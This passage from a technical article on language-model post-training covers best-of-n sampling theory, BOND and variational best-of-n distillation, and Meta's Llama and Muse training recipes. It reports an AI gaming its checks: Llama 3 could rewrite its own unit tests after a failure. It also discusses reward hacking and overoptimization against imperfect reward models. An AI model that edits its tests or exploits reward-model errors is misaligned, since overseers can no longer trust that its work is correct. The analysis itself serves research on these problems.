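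Restricting the filtering arm to prompts that GRPO can learn from did not help it, although Chaudhry had predicted before training that this would recover most of GRPO's lead. The restricted arm scored 2.7 points below filtering on the full mixed set, a difference too close to the noise to count as harm. The result counts against the broader idea that GRPO is only a data filter whose benefit SFT could copy. It doesn't refute the narrower idea that all-wrong prompts hurt Reinforce, because such prompts add few or no examples to a filtered dataset anyway.

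Filtering can also be part of an online method. In *ReST-RL* (2025), a filter selects promising beginnings of earlier answers. The policy writes new endings for them, and a version of GRPO trains it on the scored answers. On coding benchmarks, this did better than both plain GRPO and a DPO version of ReST.

### Filtering the output of reinforcement learning

Some models used rejection sampling after reinforcement learning. The best known is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek first trained a model with GRPO, then sampled several answers per prompt from it and kept the correct and readable ones, collecting about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing and factual questions, and used the combined set as SFT data for a fresh copy of the base model. It then ran another round of reinforcement learning.

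ByteDance trained Seed1.5-VL, a 2025 vision-language model, by repeating a similar cycle. The latest model from reinforcement learning answers difficult prompts, its correct answers go into the next SFT dataset, and the model trained on that dataset is the starting point for the next round of reinforcement learning.

Both recipes filter answers that online training has already improved, then use them for SFT on a model that hasn't had that training. This takes little compute and keeps the gains while removing faults such as mixed languages. Neither recipe tests filtering as an alternative to reinforcement learning, so their success is little evidence of whether filtering alone could have produced those answers. Meta used rejection sampling in another role for its Llama models, with a reward model choosing the answers.

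## Best-of-n sampling and training a model to imitate it

Filtering can improve answers without any training. In best-of-n sampling, the reference model writes $n$ answers to a user's prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The reference model's weights never change, so there is no learning rate or KL penalty to tune. When preferences change, only the reward model needs an update, as *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out. However, every reply requires generating $n$ answers.

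Best-of-n sampling has often looked better than PPO in published comparisons, so several teams have trained models to imitate it, hoping to get the same quality from a single generation. The imitations that did best still used online training.

### Win rate and KL divergence

Suppose rewards are continuous, so that no two answers tie. Let $u$ be an answer's quantile, the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that have a lower reward. For a random answer from the reference model, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ answers has a quantile below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$. Differentiating gives a density of $n u^{n-1}$, so the best-of-n policy is

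$$\pi_n(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; n\, u(y)^{n-1}$$

With $n = 4$, the very best answers become four times as likely as before, and a median answer becomes half as likely.

An answer at quantile $u$ beats a fresh answer from the reference model with probability $u$. The win rate is therefore the average of $u$:

$$\int_0^1 u \cdot n u^{n-1}\, du = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

The same result follows from symmetry. If we draw $n+1$ answers and give $n$ of them to best-of-n, each of the $n+1$ is equally likely to be the top answer, so best-of-n has the top answer with probability $n/(n+1)$.

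The KL divergence is the average logarithm of $\pi_n / \pi_{\text{ref}}$. Under the density $n u^{n-1}$ the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. The last column below gives the smallest KL at which any policy could reach the same win rate.

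| n | Win rate over the reference model | KL of best-of-n (nats) | Smallest possible KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 1.83 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 3.17 |

These win rates come from the same reward model that picked the answers, and any lead in score counts as a full win. Human raters will usually see a much smaller improvement.

For years, papers quoted the KL formula as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that in general it is only an upper bound. The formula overestimates the KL when the model is likely to write the same answer more than once. For a model with only two possible answers, equally likely, the KL can never exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is accurate when $n^2$ times the probability of the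 most likely answer is far below 1. This condition usually holds for long, open-ended replies, but not for replies to questions with one short answer, such as "What is the capital of France?"

Ties have a similar effect, which matters for verifiable rewards. If a quarter of the model's answers are correct, best-of-n can at most restrict the model to those answers, so the KL never exceeds $\log 4$, or 1.39 nats, however large $n$ is. Studies that plot best-of-n using the formula can therefore overstate its drift and make it look worse than it is.

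### How close it comes to the optimal policy

Best-of-n has the same form as the KL-regularized optimum, $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, because $u^{n-1} = e^{(n-1)\log u}$. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is the exact optimum for the reward $\log u$ with $\beta = 1/(n-1)$. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises this reward as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th, since both double the percentile $u$. So the objective puts more weight on avoiding bad answers than on finding exceptional ones. It also uses only the order of the reward model's scores, not their scale.

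If the goal is win rate, the reward to maximize is $u$, and the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{u/\beta}$. The last column of the table comes from that policy. For the same win rate, best-of-4 uses about 0.02 nats more KL than the optimal policy, and best-of-16 uses less than 0.002 nats more. This explains much of best-of-n's reputation, because even a perfect reinforcement learning run could hardly beat it on a plot of win rate against KL when win rate is measured with the reward model used for training.

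The case for average reward is weaker, because it depends on how the scores are spread. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-n and the KL-regularized optimum become equivalent as answers get longer, but only in a simplified setting where tokens are independent and $n$ grows exponentially with length. Neither condition holds in practice. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives an approximate match for finite $n$, under assumptions it calls strong. The matching $\beta$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{2 \log n}$, so squaring $n$ reduces it by a factor of only about 1.4.

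A small change to best-of-n removes the need for such assumptions. Soft best-of-n picks one of the $n$ answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked, instead of always taking the top one. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the method's output distribution approaches the KL-regularized optimum, with a KL gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. All these results are about the policy that reinforcement learning aims for, and a real PPO run may end up well short of it.

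### Early comparisons with reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021) trained GPT-3 models to answer questions by browsing the web. The team first fine-tuned them on about 6,000 human demonstrations and trained reward models on about 16,000 comparisons. It then improved the 175-billion-parameter model's answers with PPO, best-of-64 sampling, or both. Human raters preferred the PPO model's answers to the fine-tuned model's 58% of the time, and preferred the best-of-64 answers to the fine-tuned model's 68% of the time. Combining the two methods gave little benefit over best-of-64 alone.

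Best-of-64 used more compute at inference in this comparison, since it could browse and answer 64 times per question. The team suggested this as one reason for its lead, along with the chance to visit more websites and judge the findings afterwards. They also noted that the reward model was trained mainly on answers from the fine-tuned model and best-of-n, so it may have been less reliable on the PPO policy's answers. PPO also needed tuning, as did the fine-tuned baseline. Adjusting the baseline's number of fine-tuning passes and sampling temperature closed much of the gap that the team had originally seen between it and PPO.

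Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when either method pushes too hard against an imperfect reward model. A 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for human raters and labeled 100,000 comparisons. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from these labels, and best-of-n and PPO then optimized the proxies. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

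$$R_{\text{best-of-n}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. Both curves rise and then fall. Best-of-n peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and PPO peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, where the KL is about 10 nats.

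Whether best-of-n or PPO looks better depends on the plot's horizontal axis. Best-of-n improves much faster when plotted against KL, because PPO drifts further for the same gain. The two look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although PPO starts slightly behind and reaches a higher peak gold score. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is a poor way to compare how hard different methods have optimized, because a policy can drift in ways that increase KL without affecting reward. A reward-KL plot alone is therefore weak evidence that best-of-n beats reinforcement learning. PPO may also have had room to improve, since it ran mostly on default settings.

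### Reward hacking and cost as n grows

A larger $n$ also gives the reward model more chances to make a mistake, so the highest-scoring answer among thousands may be one that it badly overrates. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which best-of-n's shortfall from the best policy is at least proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ times the reward model's error. Some problems also affect other methods. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) considers a reward model that gives the same top score to a group of answers when only some of them are good. No algorithm that relies on those scores can distinguish the good ones.

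Dropping the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score.

More preference data raises the peak gold score, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and tried values of $n$ up to 8,192. The peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about equally well, but growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse.

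Aouad and colleagues also tested an idealized version of KL-regularized reinforcement learning by reweighting the 8,192 answers to each prompt in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$. The same law fitted almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.991 against 0.992 for best-of-n. This supports the view that the two ideal policies behave alike, but they didn't train any policies.

A reward model that scores more conservatively can improve best-of-n sampling. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained one to give lower scores to the answers that best-of-n selects, while still fitting the preference data. On Reddit summarization, this raised best-of-n's win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%, a useful gain, though the human summaries still won most comparisons.

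Compute usually limits $n$ before it reaches the thousands. Going from 16 to 64 answers quadruples the compute and raises the theoretical win rate by only 4.4 points. Sampling more answers also helps little on problems that the model almost never solves. At a success rate of one in a thousand, 64 attempts have about a 6% chance of including a correct answer. *WebGPT* used 4 samples for its smallest model, 16 for the middle one and 64 for the largest, aiming for the most efficient use of a given amount of inference compute.

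### Fine-tuning on the winners

The obvious way to avoid this extra computation is to generate the best-of-n answers once and run SFT on them, as RAFT does in each round. SFT on winners minimizes the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which heavily penalizes a policy for giving a winning answer almost no probability but only mildly for leaving some probability on bad answers. Minimizing the backward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_n)$, instead strongly discourages answers that best-of-n would almost never return, but the policy may end up producing only a few kinds of winning answer.

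SFT on winners did poorly in both of the main distillation studies. Sessa and colleagues trained a T5 model to imitate best-of-8 on XSum, a news summarization dataset. Training on the forward divergence alone, which is equivalent to SFT on winners, produced clearly lower-ranked summaries than training that included the backward divergence. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 models trained with SFT on winners to write positive film reviews couldn't combine high reward with low KL.

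BoNBoN, another method that Amini and colleagues tested, also learns from the worst of the $n$ answers. It adds an IPO-style loss on the best and worst answers to the SFT loss on the best. Since the exact best-of-n policy is known, so is the right target for the gap between their log-ratios. On average it is

$$(n-1)\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n-1}\right)$$

or about 18 for $n = 8$. All the answers still come from the reference model, so this is offline training.

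### BOND

BOND (best-of-N distillation), from Google DeepMind, trains the policy to match the best-of-n distribution directly. It first estimates the quantile of the policy's answer by sampling extra answers to the same prompt from the reference model (16 in the XSum experiments) and calculating the share that score no higher than the policy's answer. The logarithm of that share is the reward. An answer that matches or beats 12 of the 16 gets $\log 0.75$, or −0.29, while one that matches or beats only one gets −2.77.

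Errors in this estimate matter more as $n$ grows, because the formula raises the quantile to the power $n-1$. Mistaking a quantile of 0.9 for 0.8 changes an answer's target probability by a factor of 2.3 at $n = 8$ and about 1,700 at $n = 64$.

The method's second component is its loss, a weighted average of the forward and backward divergences known as the Jeffreys divergence. The forward part is SFT on the best-of-n winners. The backward part is a policy gradient on answers newly sampled from the policy, with the log-quantile as reward and a KL penalty. On XSum, equal weights reduced both divergences and raised the quantiles about as much as the backward part alone did.

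The third is a moving anchor, which avoids the need for a large $n$. Taking the best of two answers that are each already the best of two is the same as best-of-4, and ten rounds of best-of-2 amount to best-of-1,024. BOND therefore trains the policy to imitate best-of-2 or best-of-4 sampling from an anchor model, then moves the anchor to the improved policy and repeats. On XSum, runs with a fixed anchor stopped improving, and did so sooner when $n$ was smaller, while runs with a moving anchor kept gaining reward for about the same increase in KL.

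The practical version, J-BOND, needs three answers per prompt, one from the policy and two from the anchor. SFT uses the better anchor answer. The policy's answer gets a reward of $-\log 16$ if it scores below both anchor answers and 0 otherwise. A median answer scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is $-\tfrac14 \log 16 = \log 0.5$, which is the correct log-quantile for a median answer. After every step, the anchor's weights move slightly towards the policy's.

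Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, on Gemma 7B and a set of conversational prompts. They ran REINFORCE with KL penalties of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, sampling two answers per prompt and using the reward of each as the baseline for the other. J-BOND reached a higher reward at a given KL than all four runs. This may partly be because REINFORCE was penalized for moving away from the original model, while J-BOND's reference moved along with the policy. A REINFORCE run with the same moving reference would have tested this. The comparison also scored both methods with the reward used for training, so it can't rule out reward hacking.

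Google used J-BOND in 2024 for Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1. Gemma 1.1 7B did better than Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 on safety and instruction following, but the two models differ in far more than their preference training.

### Variational best-of-n

Amini and colleagues use only the backward divergence and minimize it with PPO. A simplified version of their objective shows how little it differs from ordinary KL-regularized training:

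$$(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\log u(y)] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $n$ only controls the strength of the penalty, so imitating best-of-100 doesn't require 100 answers at each step. The extra computation happens before training, when the reference model generates a batch of answers to each prompt to estimate quantiles. In the film-review task, 32 answers per prompt took ten minutes on one GPU and gave competitive results. Training then took as long as ordinary PPO.

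In that task, a sentiment classifier provided the reward. Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 with each method at several penalty strengths, then counted the runs on the Pareto front, which are those that no other run beat on one measure without doing worse on the other.

| Method | Share of the front: win rate against KL | Share of the front: average reward against KL |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n | 50% | 50% |
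| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

DPO, which trained on six reference-model reviews per prompt, had a much higher win rate than PPO but a lower average reward. Someone who saw only the win rates could report that offline training had beaten online training. PPO's 4% win rate is also weak evidence because PPO ran on a software package's default settings, apart from the penalty.

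The second experiment gave stronger evidence, because a separate, larger reward model judged the outputs. Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, was trained to summarize Reddit posts, with $n = 100$. The PPO baseline used a KL penalty of 0.05 and settings that closely followed an earlier study of PPO on this task. Variational best-of-n beat the SFT model clearly more often than PPO did at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, and about as often at 0.75 and 1. DPO and BoNBoN were competitive only at the two lower temperatures. Actual best-of-100 sampling beat every trained model at every temperature, so distillation recovered only part of its advantage.

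### Which of these methods are online

| Method | Answers it trains on | Online? |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on winners, one pass | Winners from the reference model | No |
| BoNBoN | Best and worst answers from the reference model | No |
| BOND with a fixed anchor | The policy's own answers, plus winners from the reference model | Yes, for the backward part |
| J-BOND | The policy's own answers, plus winners from the moving anchor | Yes |
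| Variational best-of-n | The policy's own answers | Yes |

J-BOND's lead over REINFORCE and variational best-of-n's lead over PPO are therefore cases of one online method outperforming another. They suggest that a log-quantile reward, or a moving anchor, can improve online training. *Faster WIND* (2024) continues in this direction by treating repeated best-of-n distillation as a game in which the goal is for the policy to have a higher win rate than every rival.

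The poor results of SFT on winners don't show how much fresh sampling matters either. Switching from the forward to the backward divergence makes training use the policy's own answers, but it also penalizes bad ones, and neither study separated these two effects.

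## Meta's Llama recipes: from PPO to DPO and back to online training

Meta has used most of these methods in its Llama models. Llama 2 combined filtering with PPO, Llama 3 replaced PPO with DPO, and Llama 4 brought back online reinforcement learning. Llama 3 looks like the best evidence for offline training, because its largest model competed with GPT-4 without an online reinforcement learning stage. But its training wasn't fully offline, since Meta kept generating new answers between rounds, and Meta published very little about the PPO runs that DPO supposedly beat.

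### Llama 2: rejection sampling, then PPO

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes five successive versions of Meta's chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Annotators compared more than 1.4 million pairs of answers in weekly batches, and the team trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Before each new version, the team collected comparisons of answers from the latest models, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the policy's answers become unlike those the reward model was trained on.

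Up to RLHF-V4, the team used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning, much like RAFT run in rounds, and kept the answers that the best available reward model scored highest. They sampled only from the 70-billion-parameter model. The smaller models trained on this stronger model's answers, so their results don't show how well a model learns from its own.

In one of these rounds, the team trained RLHF-V3 only on samples from RLHF-V2. The model improved overall but got worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. The team then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training set. Touvron and colleagues report that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but they give no figures. So the newest answers weren't enough on their own, and some older, off-policy answers helped prevent forgetting.

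After RLHF-V4, the team ran PPO on top of the rejection-sampling checkpoint before sampling again. Touvron and colleagues say the two methods differ in breadth and depth. Rejection sampling tries many answers to each prompt from a fixed model, while PPO tries one answer per prompt from a policy updated on the previous batch. They add that repeating rejection sampling in rounds reduces this difference.

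They also published their PPO settings: 512 answers per iteration, a clipping threshold of 0.2, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and a KL penalty of 0.005 for the larger models and 0.01 for the smaller ones. Training ran for 200 to 400 iterations, with early stopping. Each iteration took the 70-billion-parameter model about 330 seconds, so the full run took between 18 and 37 hours. Generating answers was initially about 20 times slower than it should have been because the software spread the model's weights across many machines. To fix this, the team gathered the weights on each machine before every round of generation.

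Touvron and colleagues measured each version's win rate against ChatGPT on 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts. With their own reward models as judges, Llama 2 passed 50% on both safety and helpfulness after RLHF-V3, before Meta added PPO. These win rates were probably inflated, since the same kind of reward model had selected Llama 2's training answers. The leads were smaller with GPT-4, a more neutral judge, though the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. Human raters, using a different set of about 4,000 prompts, preferred the 70-billion-parameter model in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% ties, which gives a win rate of about 53% excluding ties.

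Filtering alone therefore improved Llama 2 a lot. It is harder to judge how much PPO added, because the PPO stage both introduced an online algorithm and trained the model further against the reward models. A fair test would have compared PPO with another round of rejection sampling that used the same compute.

### Llama 3: six rounds of training

For the next generation, Llama 3, Meta chose SFT, rejection sampling and DPO over reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, attributes this choice to "managing complexity", one of Meta's three priorities along with data and scale. It calls reinforcement learning algorithms "less stable and harder to scale".

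Meta repeated the following procedure six times:

1. Annotators hold conversations with several recent models. For each prompt they see two answers from two different models, choose one, and rate how much better it is on a four-level scale. They can also improve the chosen answer, which gives a ranking of three: edited, chosen, rejected.
2. Meta trains a reward model on all the preference data collected so far, dropping pairs in which the two answers were close in quality.
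3. The latest chat model, or the best one for a particular skill, writes 10 to 30 answers to each prompt. The reward model picks the best.
4. Meta fine-tunes the pretrained model on these winners, together with synthetic data for particular skills and a small amount of human-curated data. For the largest models this takes 8,500 to 9,000 steps.
5. DPO then trains the resulting SFT model on the newest preference pairs, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$.

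Meta also averaged the weights of models from different experiments at the reward model, SFT and DPO stages, so the final model didn't come from a single DPO run.

The filtering in step 3 is strong. By the best-of-n formula, when scored by the reward model used for selection, the best of 10 answers beats a fresh answer from the same model 91% of the time, and the best of 30 does so 97% of the time. DPO started from a model already trained on filtered answers, so Llama 3's results can't be credited to DPO alone.

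Dropping close pairs also makes sense given how the Llama 2 reward models performed. The helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 81% of helpfulness comparisons where one answer was significantly better, but on only 55% of those where the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure.

### How close the data were to on-policy

Meta trained the reward model on every batch of preferences but used only the latest batches for DPO. Most of this recent data came from the best models of the previous rounds, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* says made it match the policy better. Meta evidently thought that answers from recent models mattered, even for an offline loss.

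The match was still imperfect. The two answers in each pair came from different models, which Meta might have trained on different data or with different recipes. Some answers came from specialist models for code or for languages other than English, and annotators had edited others. Each round's SFT started again from the pretrained model, so the model that DPO then trained was new and had generated none of the answers in the pairs. It had, however, been trained on filtered answers from closely related models.

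Meta kept the DPO data fixed within each round, then replaced it between rounds with answers from better models and new human judgments of those answers. Tang and colleagues would count this as effectively online. Training offline on only the first round's pairs would have tested fixed data much better, but Meta reports no such run.

### Two changes to the DPO loss

Meta also modified DPO to make it stable. The first change was to leave out of the loss the special tokens that mark who is speaking and where a message ends. When these tokens were included, models sometimes repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Meta suspected this happened because the tokens appear in both the preferred and the rejected answer, so training pushes the likelihood of the same token up in one and down in the other.

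The other change added an SFT term on the preferred answer:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - 0.2 \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The extra term always pushes up the probability of the preferred answer, which counteracts DPO's tendency to let the probabilities of both answers fall. According to the paper, it also helped the model keep to the desired format.

Meta doesn't specify whether the added term sums or averages over the tokens in the preferred answer, and this determines how much the term changes DPO. At the start of training, the DPO part puts a coefficient of $\beta/2 = 0.05$ on the log-probability of the preferred answer and −0.05 on that of the rejected one. If the added term sums over tokens, its coefficient is 0.2, so imitation is four times as strong as the contrastive push, and Llama 3's DPO would start out closer to filtering than to the standard method. If it averages, the coefficient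 is only about 0.0007 for an answer of 284 tokens, the average length in the preference data. Either way, Llama 3's results are evidence about a modified loss rather than plain DPO.

### The claim that DPO beat PPO

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives Meta's case for DPO over PPO in one sentence. Meta reports that it also explored on-policy algorithms such as PPO, but that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following benchmarks like IFEval. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.

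The paper gives the learning rate and $\beta$ for DPO. It reports IFEval scores of 80.4 for the final 8B model, 87.5 for the 70B and 88.6 for the 405B, alongside 85.6 for GPT-4o and 88.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta's scores are excellent for 2024, but it published no scores for its PPO models, no PPO settings, and no compute budget for either method. It also didn't specify the size of the models it compared, or whether PPO and DPO started from the same SFT checkpoint.

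The claim that DPO needed less compute is easy to believe, because PPO has to keep generating answers during training and hold extra models in memory, which is a serious burden with a 405-billion-parameter policy. DPO reuses answers that annotators have already compared. But Llama 3's full recipe also generated 10 to 30 answers per prompt for rejection sampling, and it's unclear whether Meta's comparison included any of that compute.

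The claim about performance is much harder to assess. DPO may have been better for this purpose. A learned reward model can easily miss that an answer is ten words too short, and PPO will exploit such mistakes, whereas DPO learns directly from the annotators' choices. But a poorly tuned PPO run could have produced the same result, and without settings or scores nobody outside Meta can tell which happened. Even if Meta tuned PPO well, the result would apply only to PPO with Meta's 2024 reward model, not to online DPO or to reinforcement learning with a program that checks whether answers follow the instructions.

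I would treat the sentence as a credible report of what worked for one large team, but as weak evidence that offline training matches online training in general.

### Training the 405B model on its own answers

Meta also tested self-training without a filter. In early experiments, training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own output didn't help and could even make it worse. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter models improved significantly when trained on data from a larger, more capable model, but Meta had no larger model to generate data for the 405-billion-parameter one.

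This may be because the SFT gradient averages to zero over a model's own unfiltered samples, so training on a finite sample adds only noise. This explanation fits Meta's case only loosely, since the model that wrote the answers wasn't exactly the same as the one trained on them. But to improve on average, a model needs some outside information about which of its answers are good.

For code, Meta got feedback by running the programs. Llama 3 wrote solutions to a wide range of programming problems, and Meta checked them with a parser and a linter (a tool that flags likely errors). The model also wrote unit tests, which Meta ran with the solutions. When a check failed, Meta gave the model the error message and had it try again. Meta kept only the dialogues that eventually passed every check, about a million, and used them for SFT.

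About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* takes this as a sign that the model learned from the feedback and improved. But the figure measures how often the model could repair its code during data generation, and Meta doesn't report benchmark scores for models trained with and without these dialogues. The checks were also imperfect, because the model could change its own tests after a failure.

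A stricter filter on other coding data lowered benchmark scores. Earlier versions of Llama 3 graded each answer for correctness and style, and Meta at first kept only those with full marks. Scores fell mainly because this removed too many of the hard prompts. Meta recovered by revising answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed. Filtering in mathematics has the same bias towards easy prompts, and here the bias outweighed the benefit of cleaner answers.

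### Llama 4: online reinforcement learning returns

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced a new training order of light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. Meta chose this order because SFT and DPO "can over-constrain the model". A model that already answers in a narrow way explores less during reinforcement learning, and Meta found that this lowered accuracy, particularly in reasoning, coding and mathematics.

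Meta therefore cut back the SFT data, using Llama models to grade the examples for difficulty and removing more than half of them as too easy. It removed 95% for Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters that served as a teacher for the others. During reinforcement learning, Meta alternated between training the model and using it to filter the prompts, keeping those of medium or high difficulty. Meta applied DPO last, to deal with remaining problems with response quality.

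During Behemoth's training, Meta also filtered out prompts with zero advantage. In GRPO, this happens when all the sampled responses to a prompt get the same reward, so the filter suggests that Meta used GRPO or something similar, but Meta doesn't name the algorithm.

The explanation about exploration is plausible. Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT++ slowed down when its policy lost entropy, and heavy SFT before reinforcement learning could narrow a policy similarly. But Meta published no scores for the alternatives, such as the same model trained on the full SFT dataset or with DPO before reinforcement learning.

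Meta's two statements about DPO are also compatible. In 2024 it reported that DPO beat PPO, especially at following instructions. In 2025 it reported that too much SFT and DPO can hold back later reinforcement learning, especially on reasoning, coding and mathematics. Llama 4 still used DPO for conversational quality.

Llama 4's benchmark scores are weak evidence that the new recipe was better. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the release, as later admitting that the "results were fudged a little bit". Meta had fine-tuned particular models to do well on prominent benchmarks, then released different ones. Meta did say in its announcement that the version of Maverick, the larger of the two released models, that scored 1417 on the LMArena leaderboard was an "experimental chat version". Meta released no language models for the next year,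 including Behemoth.

### The Muse models

Meta's next models came from a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as central to post-training and reports "smooth, predictable gains" from scaling it up. On the training problems, the single-attempt success rate and the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts both rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Accuracy also rose on problems that Muse Spark hadn't trained on.

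Success rose both in one attempt and within 16, and the second gain is more interesting. If reinforcement learning had only made the model more consistent at problems it could already solve sometimes, success within 16 attempts would have changed little. Meta takes the two gains as evidence that the model became more reliable without losing diversity in its reasoning. Havrilla and colleagues had attributed the near-tie between expert iteration and PPO to a lack of exploration, so solving more problems within 16 attempts is where one would expect online training to outperform filtering. But Meta didn't compare its training with a filtering method, and it reported the 16-attempt result only for training problems.

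The reward included a penalty for long reasoning. On some tests, such as the AIME mathematics competition, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its reasoning again and improved further. Meta doesn't name the algorithm or mention DPO. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods among the details Meta didn't disclose.

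Meta disclosed slightly more about Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model with open weights from August 2026. Meta first trained it to imitate the output probabilities of Muse Spark. Post-training then combined SFT, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, according to Meta's description reproduced by IT-Online. In on-policy distillation, the smaller model writes the answers and the larger model supplies the training signal, so the smaller model gets help with its own mistakes. The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, also lists reinforcement learning for safety, with rewards that penalize policy violations and favour helpful replies to legitimate requests.

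The newest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, came out in October 2026. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls them the next step on the company's "scaling ladder", a term Meta had also used for Muse Spark. That description is consistent with continued large-scale reinforcement learning but doesn't establish which recipe Meta used.

### What else changed between generations

The return to online training looks less dramatic if we compare how often each Llama generation got new answers:

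| Model | Main preference or reinforcement learning method | When new answers arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Rejection sampling, with PPO added after RLHF-V4 | Between versions, then throughout PPO |
| Llama 3 | Rejection sampling and DPO | Between six rounds |
| Llama 4 | Online reinforcement learning, then light DPO | Throughout the reinforcement learning stage |

None of these models was trained only on a fixed set of answers. Llama 3's training refreshed the answers less often than Llama 4's and used a different loss, so even this comparison mixes two of the differences that matter.

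Much else changed with Llama 4, and any of these changes could have affected how well a given post-training method worked. It was Meta's first model family to use a mixture of experts, in which each token activates only part of the network. It was trained on images and video as well as text, and its pretraining data were more than twice as large as Llama 3's. Interconnects' *Llama 4* notes substantial changes in size, architecture and personality.

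Meta's goals also changed between Llama 3 and Llama 4. General English conversation made up 82% of Llama 3's human preference data, while coding, reasoning and tools made up only about 13%. Meta justified online training in Llama 4 mostly by pointing to reasoning, coding and mathematics, where a program can often check the answer and reward hacking is less of a danger. A company that cares more about these tasks has good reason to switch to reinforcement learning, even if DPO remains just as good for chat.

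For Llama 4, Meta also built a system for reinforcement learning that put the different models on separate GPUs and ran them asynchronously. Meta credits it with a roughly tenfold gain in training efficiency over previous generations. Better software weakens one of the main objections to reinforcement learning in 2024, that it was hard to scale, but it doesn't change how much a model learns from each answer.

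Both the team and the technology changed with Muse. Meta began restructuring its AI work in June 2025, and Fortune (2026) reports that the new team under Alexandr Wang rebuilt the training stack from scratch over nine months. Paulina Durán, citing Bloomberg, reports that Meta also used open models from other companies, including Alibaba, OpenAI and Google, to train Muse Spark. If so, its training included outside information that a model learning only from its own answers would lack.

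Meta preferred DPO in 2024 but returned to online training with Llama 4. Llama 3 still shows that a very good chat model didn't need PPO at the time, provided its developers could collect six rounds of new answers and human judgments. Meta hasn't published a comparison of the two recipes on the same pretrained model, with the same prompts and compute, so we can't tell whether online training itself made the difference.

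## Open recipes that relied on DPO: Tülu, OLMo, Nemotron and Qwen

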